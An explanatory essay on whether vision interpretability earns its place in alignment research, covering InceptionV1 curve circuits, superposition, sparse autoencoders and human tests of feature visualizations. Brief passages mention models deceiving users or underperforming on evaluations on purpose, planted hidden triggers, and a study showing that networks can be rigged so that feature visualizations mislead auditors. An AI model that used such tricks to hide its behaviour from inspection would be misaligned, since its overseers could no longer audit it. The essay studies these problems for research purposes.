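# Whether vision interpretability still earns its place in alignment research

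## What vision interpretability is, and what is being asked of it

Vision interpretability is the study of how neural networks that take in or produce images compute their outputs. It covers classifiers that name the object in a photograph, image generators, and the vision parts of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, usually images and text. Much of it is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, down to individual numbers where possible.

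Modern vision interpretability largely began with the study of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people want, have since moved most of their interpretability effort to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some people kept working on images or came back to them. People disagree about whether they should, and whether anyone should fund that work for the sake of alignment.

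### Inside an image network

A picture enters a classifier as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Layers of neurons then transform those numbers. A neuron here is only a small piece of arithmetic: it multiplies each output of the layer before by a fixed number, a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols,

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

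where the x's are the earlier outputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every picture, while the activations change with each one. Suppose a neuron responds to cars. It might have a large positive weight from an earlier neuron that responds to wheels, so that a photograph of a street gives it a high activation and a photograph of a beach gives it zero. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so the car need not stand in the middle.

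A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a dog's floppy ear. InceptionV1's features get more complex from layer to layer. Google Research's 2017 notice for the article *Feature Visualization* gives the order as edges, textures, patterns, then parts of objects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the programme of studying circuits, identify a feature with a direction, which is a weighted mix of the neurons in one layer and in the simplest case a single neuron. But the definition is not settled, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three working definitions and are tentative even about the one they prefer.

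To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can search photographs for the ones that activate it most, or they can generate a picture that activates it, which is called feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to raise it, and repeat. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but doesn't resemble anything. One remedy is to jitter, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, which suppresses patterns that stop activating the neuron after such small changes. One neuron in InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because, when the three researchers generated several pictures for it and pushed them to differ from one another, they got cats, foxes and cars.

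A neuron like that, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues studied the same neuron and found that it responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They concluded that these have no subtle property in common that would explain the mixture.

A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable computation. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and its weights show that wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part raise its activation. Claims like this are appealing largely because they can turn out false. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight, then edit it and check. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret this way. If a neuron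 with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible links that nobody can consider separately.

In the layer after the car circuit, the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, so a strong dog signal looks slightly like a car. Olah and colleagues suggest that the network can still tell dogs and cars apart, while using fewer neurons, as long as the two don't appear in the same picture.

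Elhage and colleagues later produced the effect on purpose. They trained tiny networks to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but represented more than two, with some interference between them, when the features were mostly absent. Because Elhage and colleagues had made the data themselves, they had ground truth, an answer known independently of the interpretability method. They say it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

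Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the layer's list of activations, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on a given picture. Most of the f's are zero for any one picture, which is why the method is called "sparse". *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes SAEs trained on five early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers. One neuron in these layers responds to the boundaries of objects, most strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton's SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for furry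 boundaries at the same angle. Gorton presents this and similar cases as examples and does not try to show how common they are. SAEs also lose some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, reports that language models get noticeably worse when an SAE's reconstruction replaces their original activations.

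InceptionV1 belongs to an older family of designs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, the architecture of modern language models, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph becomes a sequence of 196 patches, which the network processes much as a language model processes tokens, the words and word fragments of a text. The design includes very little information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn this from data.

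The vision transformer therefore needs a lot of training data. With 1.3 million training pictures, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and with 14 million to 300 million it approached or beat the best results of the day. The original versions had from 86 million to 632 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and the two smaller ones copied their layout from BERT, a language model. For interpretability, this similarity to language models is what matters most, because a method written for one kind of transformer has at least a chance of working on the other.

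### What alignment research wants from it

Developers mostly test AI systems from outside, by giving a model inputs and judging its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues list behaviour that such tests may miss: a model may deceive its users, underperform on an evaluation on purpose, or shape dishonest answers to fit what a user already believes. A finite set of tests also cannot cover every situation that a system will meet in use, including the rare input that sets off a hidden flaw. Researchers hope that reading a model's internal computation would let them find dangerous goals or deception, or predict how the model will act in new situations. Where they cannot yet study the failure they fear, they can use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the future problem. Most of these hopes are not yet realized. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that, as of January 2025,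 interpretability as a whole, including work on text, had produced few tools that make leading systems safer in the real world.

InceptionV1 only assigns one of a thousand labels to a photograph, so nobody fears it. An alignment case for studying networks like it has to be either that what researchers learn carries over to the systems people do fear, or that those systems contain image networks of their own.

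### From InceptionV1 to vision transformers

The circuit work on InceptionV1, which Gorton calls the original project of mechanistic interpretability, grew out of the feature visualizations of 2017. It lasted until about 2021, when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published *Curve Circuits* (2021), a study of how the network detects curves. Much of the effort then moved to language models. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) describes most mechanistic interpretability research as work on language models, and its extension to vision transformers as "less mature".

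A smaller revival began around 2023, focused on vision transformers and multimodal models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a 2023 tool for tracing causes inside BLIP, a model that connects images and text. It also cites a paper from a 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Researchers now often apply methods from language models to vision models. According to *IRIS* (2026), they first established SAEs on language models, then adapted them to vision transformers and to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

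In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing method for finding circuits automatically to vision transformers. They take a photograph of a zebra, for example, and a copy in which software has painted background over the animal. Then they go through the connections between the network's parts one by one, replace the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the copy, and discard each connection whose replacement barely affects the network's answer. The remaining connections are the candidate circuit for zebras, which counts as faithful if the network can still do the task with that circuit alone. They claim to be the first to find circuits of connections, as opposed to sets of neurons, in vision transformers. As recently as October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) described the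 mechanistic study of these networks as "still emerging".

### Three questions in one

The question of whether vision interpretability earns its place in alignment research may be about whether the field as a whole should include some vision work, as a hedge against relying on one kind of model or as a source of ideas. It may also be about where the next researcher or grant should go, given who already works on what. Or it may be about one person's choice. An answer about the average researcher won't settle what a student who knows a lot about image networks and little about language models should do for the next five years.

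These questions can have different answers even when everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose a field has a hundred people, and we measure useful results per person per year. Language work yields 2, however many people do it. Vision work yields 4 for each of the first five people, who pick up the neglected problems, and 1 for everybody after them. The field should then have five people on vision. If it already does, the next grant should go to language, where each person would produce 2 results instead of 1. But the student should work on vision if, because of her training, she would produce 3 results there and only 1 in language.

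People who say that extra effort should go to language models don't necessarily disagree with people who say that the field should keep some vision work. They may disagree about the numbers, which nobody has measured.

It also matters who already does this work. Computer-vision researchers now publish mechanistic work at their own conferences and for their own reasons. If alignment researchers can read it, there is less reason to pay for more, however good the work is, unless computer-vision researchers leave out the questions that alignment most needs answered.

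### The claims in dispute

Most of the argument comes down to five claims, the last of which counts against the vision work.

1. People can check an image feature by looking at it, more directly than they can check a feature in a language model.
2. Image models make cheaper testbeds, that is, models that researchers study because they can try out and score methods on them, whether or not the models are dangerous themselves.
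3. Findings and methods transfer: what researchers learn on image models carries over to language models.
4. Images lie closer to the physical world than text does, so image networks show something about how AI systems represent that world which language models do not.
5. The serious risk now sits in language models and in agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps (by using a computer, for example), so work on image models is a detour.

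## What it means to check a feature by looking at it

Someone who claims that a neuron detects curves may be wrong, so researchers need ways to check. The best argument for studying image models is that they offer more ways to check such claims than language models do. The argument has four steps.

1. People are good at seeing, so pictures of what activates a neuron often suggest at once which property of the input it tracks.
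2. Experimenters can test that guess, because they can draw or adjust pictures as they like and measure how the neuron's activation changes.
3. If the guess holds up, they can read the weights to find out how the network computes the feature, and check their account by building the same thing themselves.
4. A part of a network that people understand this well can then serve as a known answer for testing new methods, including methods meant for language models.

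People who make this argument often say that vision has "ground truth", which can mean three things. The first is recognition, where a person looks at the pictures that activate a neuron and sees that they all contain floppy ears. The second is a controlled input, where an experimenter draws an arc of known radius at a known angle, so nobody can dispute what the picture contains. The third is a known mechanism, where somebody wrote the computation or planted it in the network, and so knows how it works.

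Recognizing what a picture shows, controlling the input, and knowing the network's mechanism support very different conclusions. Recognition hardly counts as ground truth, if that means an answer known independently of the method, because here looking is the method. A controlled input establishes what is in the picture but not what the network does with it. Only a known mechanism supplies the answer that an interpretability method ought to return. An argument that switches between these kinds of evidence can make recognizing something in a picture seem like proof.

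### Ten neurons that detect curves

The most thorough example is a family of ten curve-detecting neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, the fifth layer from the input. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons for *Curve Detectors* because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. Most accepted that first layers often learn to detect edges, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that the team could follow every connection back to the input. InceptionV1 learned to detect curves even though its training rewarded only correct labels for photographs.

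The team split "this neuron detects curves" into four claims: that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that tends to accompany them; that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that it has no meaningful second function; and that the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

Feature visualization produced a curve every time, even when the team optimised the pictures to differ from one another. This is good evidence that the curve neurons don't respond about equally to several unrelated things. But an optimised picture shows only what activates a neuron most. The neuron could still respond weakly to something else, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones.

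The team studied how one neuron, number 379, responded to photographs. It fires (has an activation above zero) in 11% of cases. The team sampled photographs at every level of activation instead of taking only the top ones. The highest activations came from curves much like the optimised picture, and weakly positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off angle. Before negative values were set to zero, straight lines gave totals near zero, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation gave the most negative totals.

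Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most were of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. The team used attribution to rule this out. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, so each weighted input is exactly what one earlier neuron contributed to the total. The team generated a picture from these contributions for each photograph, and the pictures showed the curved edges.

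Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the neuron's activations. His labels matched the activations well when activations were high. At lower activations, many images he had marked as unrelated still activated the neuron. Attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because he was seeing afterimages after hundreds of images. The team concluded that in these cases the neuron detects curves better than a person.

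That may well be right, but the human labels were supposed to check the account of the neuron. Where the two disagreed, the team instead used the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels. When each activation level is weighted by how often it occurs, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves make up only 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but recognising curves by eye could not have settled whether that was correct.

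Drawn curves are better evidence because they need no labelling. The team measured tuning curves, a standard neuroscience method that plots a neuron's response against one property of the input. When they rotated natural images, each neuron's response peaked at one angle and fell on both sides, and as one neuron's response faded, another's began. They then drew artificial curves, varying angle and radius separately, and some of these activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour and lighting made little difference.

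The neurons tolerate such a wide range of radii that they respond a little even to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape at the right angle. As a control, the team also drew sharp corners and rounded them off step by step. The rounder the shape, the higher the maximum activation, as one would expect from a curve detector.

The drawings also showed that even these neurons are fragile. Barely visible changes in angle or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations. Photographs would hardly have shown this, since no two of them differ only by a slight change of angle.

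Tuning curves also helped with a feature that is harder to name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a paper from the same project, describes neurons that fire where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. This often happens at the edge of an object, but the neurons also fire where no object ends, so it would be wrong to call them "boundary detectors".

### Reading the weights and writing new ones

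*Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata and colleagues, explains how the neurons produce these responses by tracing the family back through the earlier layers. Edge detectors feed line detectors and small curve detectors, which feed the curve neurons of layer 3b. A curve neuron has positive weights from the line and small-curve detectors that lie along its preferred arc, each angled to match the arc at that point.

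Olah wrote in a 2021 call for research proposals from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. That is too many for anyone to read one at a time, but the ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed them, so an explanation of one carries over to the rest. Olah estimates that such symmetries can simplify circuits in the early layers by as much as a factor of 50.

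Cammarata and colleagues then set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how lines and edges build curves. They showed the same drawn curves to the hand-written neurons and the natural ones, and the responses of the hand-written neurons approximated those of the natural ones across a range of angles and radii. This is a strong test of an explanation because someone who misunderstood the circuit would be unlikely to build a working copy.

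The experiment measured how closely the activations of the hand-written neurons matched those of the originals on drawings. It didn't measure how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-written neurons in place of its own, and they work less well than the originals on colour and texture. Even so, Olah judged in 2021 that his criteria for fully reverse engineering a network had all "roughly" been met for the curve circuits. This is the closest anyone has come to knowing the mechanism of a learned part of InceptionV1.

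The team expected to spend a week studying the curve family and spent months. They say they had understood the basics at first glance, and they consider optimised pictures and dataset examples together to be strong evidence of what a neuron does. Their first impression was right, but we know that only because of the months of work that followed. One confirmed case doesn't tell us how often first impressions are right. Finding that out would take experiments on how people read such pictures.

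### A known answer for a newer method

The curve family later provided a possible example of superposition, a use its discoverers had not planned. When they plotted the responses of all the curve neurons in layer 3b around a circle, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones, at angles where no single neuron responded strongly. The layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles and partly fill the gaps. Superposition would explain both the gaps and the double curve neurons. The network may represent the missing angles by spreading them over several neurons.

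This gave Gorton a way to check sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE that works should find the known curve detectors. If the superposition hypothesis is right, it should also find detectors for the missing angles and split the double curve neurons into separate features. Gorton trained an SAE on the part of layer 3b where the curve neurons are concentrated and tested its features with the same kind of drawn curves the earlier team used. Some features closely matched known neurons, and others detected curves at several of the missing angles.

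One double curve neuron split less neatly, mainly into three features: two ordinary curve detectors, one for each angle, and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on having many features active at once. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened.

Gorton could recognise the leftover as suspicious only because people already understood curves. With an unfamiliar feature, a researcher would see three dictionary entries and have no way to tell whether one was an artefact or how strong the penalty should be. This is the best argument I know for keeping a well-understood piece of a network around.

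Testing the new features with drawn curves shows what they respond to, but not whether later layers of InceptionV1 use them. Gorton calls the work a very early report. A known answer also holds only for the exact network that people studied. A popular copy of InceptionV1, converted to different software, had small differences in one kind of layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour, which Gorton had to correct first.

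### The same neuron, three meanings

Checking a feature by looking is much harder with text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

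The team then checked how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction in the layer, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

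So a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron meant anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Different collections occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each collection share a different topic. The researchers also say that annotator mistakes may have contributed.

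Comparing neuron 221 with neuron 379 doesn't show that images are easier to interpret than text, because the two studies also differ in layer and method. The BERT study looked at the model's final layer, where features are likely to be complicated, and relied on the top ten examples. The study of neuron 379 looked at an early layer, where features are simple, and it sampled every level of activation, drew its own inputs and read the weights. Someone who had looked only at the top photographs for neuron 379 would have seen many clocks, and might have seen something else in a collection without clocks. Gorton, who cites the BERT paper, sampled photographs from ten levels of activation to avoid the same mistake.

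### Images, or inputs that one can control?

Most of what made the work on curve detectors convincing doesn't depend on images. Feature visualization needs an input that can change by tiny amounts, which pixels can but words can't, because there is nothing a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog" that a person could read. Tuning curves need a property that varies smoothly, such as angle. Sound would meet both needs, with pitch or loudness in place of angle.

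Researchers need pictures even less when they already know the mechanism. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a test of SAEs on lists of numbers that don't come from images. The researchers planted 48 geometric structures in the data, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, then combined a few at a time and added noise. Because they knew every structure exactly, they could tell whether an SAE had captured all of it. SAEs did best at an intermediate level of sparsity, and when an SAE failed to capture a structure, the researchers could sometimes still recover it from the SAE's features. Researchers can also plant a known mechanism, such as a hidden trigger, in an image network, but they can do the same in other kinds of network.

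That leaves recognition as the advantage specific to images, and it is the weakest of the three as evidence. It still helps researchers choose which curves to draw, and without a good first guess they wouldn't know which of countless possible experiments to run. Images are unusual in allowing both quick guesses and precise tests for the same neuron, at least when the feature is a simple shape.

For more complex features, text can be easier to control than images. An experimenter can replace "Paris" with "Rome" in a sentence and leave every other word alone, but it is harder to change the pattern on a bird's breast in a photograph without also changing the light, the feathers or the pose. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) gives this difficulty as a reason why researchers still judge vision SAEs mostly by hand-picked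 examples and indirect measures.

### Beyond the early layers

In InceptionV1, features become harder to check by looking one layer after the curve family, where researchers have to decide whether a neuron represents a shape or an object. Neuron 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest it is better described as responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *Curve Detectors* interprets it as a tilted-circle detector and uses it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

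An experimenter can vary the angle of a curve, but "cup" has no single number to vary. One alternative is to build scenes from known parts. Klotz and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark by Fel and others that pastes separate objects into collages and checks whether an SAE has an entry for each object. They think the collages may be too simple to test larger SAEs.

Their own solution was to edit photographs. For one dataset, synCUB, they used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the same bird, pose and background. For another, synCOCO, they removed all objects of one kind, such as umbrellas, from a busy scene. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, and used human labels on ordinary photographs to find which dictionary entries went with each attribute. Then they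 checked whether those entries switched on or off as they should in the edited pairs.

For each pair, the response δ is 1 if the matched entries switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average response to added attributes minus the average response to removed ones:

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

An SAE that always responded correctly would score 2 on the birds, where each edit swaps one attribute for another, and 1 on the scenes, where edits only remove objects. An SAE whose entries merely tend to occur alongside an attribute should score lower, because the edit changes nothing else in the picture.

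Klotz and colleagues first ran this test and several existing measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. A useful measure should tell these apart. Their score fell to nearly zero for the untrained SAE and the random activations. One existing measure, the similarity of the images that activate an entry, hardly changed. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another, which measures whether similar images stay similar after passing through the SAE. Researchers who relied on these measures could have judged an SAE to be good when it had learned nothing.

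The edited pictures also revealed a problem that the labels alone would not have shown. With one common type of SAE on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the human labels better up to a point, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then dropped sharply. The larger dictionaries had more entries that happened to coincide with an attribute, but fewer that responded when the attribute changed. The pattern varied with the type of SAE and the dataset, but Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes overall.

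This extends controlled inputs well past curves and into modern networks. The control is looser, though, because an edited bird differs in exactly one attribute only if the editing model worked as intended, whereas a program draws an arc at exactly the angle specified. Klotz and colleagues checked the edits with a classifier and then by eye, so the controlled input here still depends on someone recognising what is in a picture. Any errors or gaps in the human labels also affect the test.

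It also concerns only what the SAE's entries respond to. Nobody has read the weights behind CLIP's spotted-breast feature and written a substitute by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves. Olah estimated in 2021 that people had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and that the curve circuit was the largest example so far. That circuit has 50,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the smallest of the original vision transformers. Rotational symmetry made it manageable, and Olah left open whether later layers, or language models, have any symmetry that would help as much.

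## When looking misleads: tests of visual explanations

People who looked at pictures of the curve detectors correctly guessed what the neurons respond to, and months of experiments confirmed it. But a researcher studying thousands of neurons can't spend months on each, and will often have little more than the pictures. Since 2020, a group centred in Tübingen has used methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, to measure how much people learn from the pictures alone.

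### Predicting which picture activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate units of InceptionV1. A unit here is one neuron's set of weights applied across the whole picture, with the activations averaged. In the standard version of the task, one side of the screen showed pictures that strongly activate a unit, and the other showed pictures that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. For example, a participant who noticed that the unit responds to floppy ears would pick a photograph of a spaniel over one of a bridge.

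Participants had to choose even when they had no idea, which is why the task is called "forced choice". Someone who learns nothing from the reference images will pick the right photograph 50% of the time by chance.

The reference images were either feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method, or photographs, which the team had meant only as a baseline. The 10 participants in the first experiment scored 82% with feature visualizations and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. With a single reference image, which is all that many publications print, scores fell to 65% for feature visualizations and 73% for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people.

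Critics had wondered whether the circuit researchers' published visualizations were hand-picked and unrepresentative. One result favours the researchers, since units that looked especially interpretable scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

Feature visualization was supposed to have a different advantage, which is that an optimised picture should contain only what causes a unit to activate. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first authors. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the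 square to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more.

| Reference images | Which of two photographs? (2020) | Which of two covered copies? (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Participants without reference images still scored 60% in the second task, presumably because they could guess that covering a dog has more effect than covering the sky behind it. Feature visualizations raised the score by about seven points. Photographs helped as much, as did a mixture of the two and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The experts showed the same pattern. Even if optimised pictures isolate causes, people don't seem able to identify those causes from them.

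### Larger and newer networks

There were reasons to hope that scale would make networks easier to interpret. Larger networks have more units, so they might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

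With photographs as reference images, participants scored around 80% on all nine networks, and most differences between networks weren't significant. They scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. For every network, participants scored higher with photographs than with feature visualizations.

The 80% score came from a test in which the two photographs in the middle were from the very ends of the unit's range. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Scores dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell nearly to chance. The team checked whether the milder photographs might belong to a separate kind of response, but found no sign of one, because the activations tapered off smoothly.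 So people who can recognise what activates a unit most may know little about what it does the rest of the time.

Human tests are expensive: scoring every unit of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. For each of the two photographs in a task, it calculates

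d = (average similarity to the strongly activating references) − (average similarity to the weakly activating references)

It then turns the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

Here d₁ belongs to the right photograph and d₂ to the wrong one, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. If d₁ and d₂ are equal, p is 0.5, which is chance. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 tasks.

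These scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow, and at 0.98 for whole networks. The software also predicted which units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. When they tracked one network during training, its score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network got more accurate. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replace them with more complex ones.

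InceptionV1's units were the easiest to read of all 835 networks. This makes it harder to generalize from the best-known examples, such as its curve and floppy-ear detectors, to other image networks. But the averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, so the other networks weren't far behind.

The software's success also casts doubt on the forced-choice test itself. The software only compares how pictures look and does not model what any unit computes. If that is enough to match human scores, people may also be matching pictures without forming any idea of the unit. This might partly explain why photographs did better than feature visualizations, since participants also had to choose between photographs. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's most activating pictures look alike. It is weak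 evidence that the unit does anything useful, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns just as readily in random directions of BERT.

### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map is a heat map of a single photograph, meant to mark the pixels that mattered for the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and making the map again each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map of a bird photograph still marks the same parts of the bird, the original map can't have shown what the network had learned.

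Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map however many layers the team randomised. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's answer.

In a second test, the team trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

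An edge detector, a simple program with no neural network, produces maps that look strikingly like those of the failed methods. People see the outline of the bird, know that the bird ought to matter, and accept the map. Other methods fail less obviously. Some multiply the gradient by the value of each pixel. A black background has a value of zero, so it stays blank whatever the network does, and the digit's shape shows through. With two methods of this type, the bird remained visible after randomisation, even though the signs, which distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, were no longer related to the original ones.

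The attribution used for neuron 379 doesn't have this problem at its core, because random weights would have given different contributions.

### Feature visualizations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualization depends on the network by construction, but it can still mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering InceptionV1. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised pictures, which is easy because optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. They then connected the classifier to a new unit. Suppose one existing unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is an optimised picture. Visualizing the new unit therefore produces a picture of doughnuts, although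 on photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

The team did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimised pictures usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The team added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds that of any photograph. In ResNet-50, this made all 512 units of one layer produce almost the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

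Ordinary training presumably doesn't build such switches, but a company with something to hide from an auditor could. The team also tested whether anything similar happens in an unaltered network. They took the last layer of the original InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one known label, and compared how the network processes a visualization of "cat", for example, with how it processes photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the visualization activates the cat unit largely through different processing than a photograph of a cat does.

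This is a reason to doubt visualizations of late layers. The team ran this check only on last-layer visualizations, so its implications are less clear for a curve neuron in the fifth layer, which has few layers before it and whose connections people have traced.

They also proved a limit on what feature visualization can guarantee, even if the optimisation works perfectly. The idea is as follows.

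1. Treat a unit as a function f that gives every possible picture x an activation f(x) between 0 and 1.
2. A perfect visualization supplies four facts: the picture with the highest activation, the picture with the lowest, and those two activations.
3. Somebody uses these facts to predict f(x) for a new picture. Whatever her method is, the same four facts always lead her to the same prediction.
4. For each unit there is another with the same four facts that behaves very differently on other pictures.
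5. She makes the same predictions for both units, so she must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

For example, suppose pictures differ in only one respect, which runs from 0 to 1, and two units both have activation 0 at the start and 1 at the end. The first unit stays near 0 until just before the end, while the second jumps almost to 1 right after the start. Halfway along, their activations are 0.01 and 0.99. Any single prediction for both units is off by at least 0.49 for one of them, and a person who had seen no pictures could do that well by guessing 0.5.

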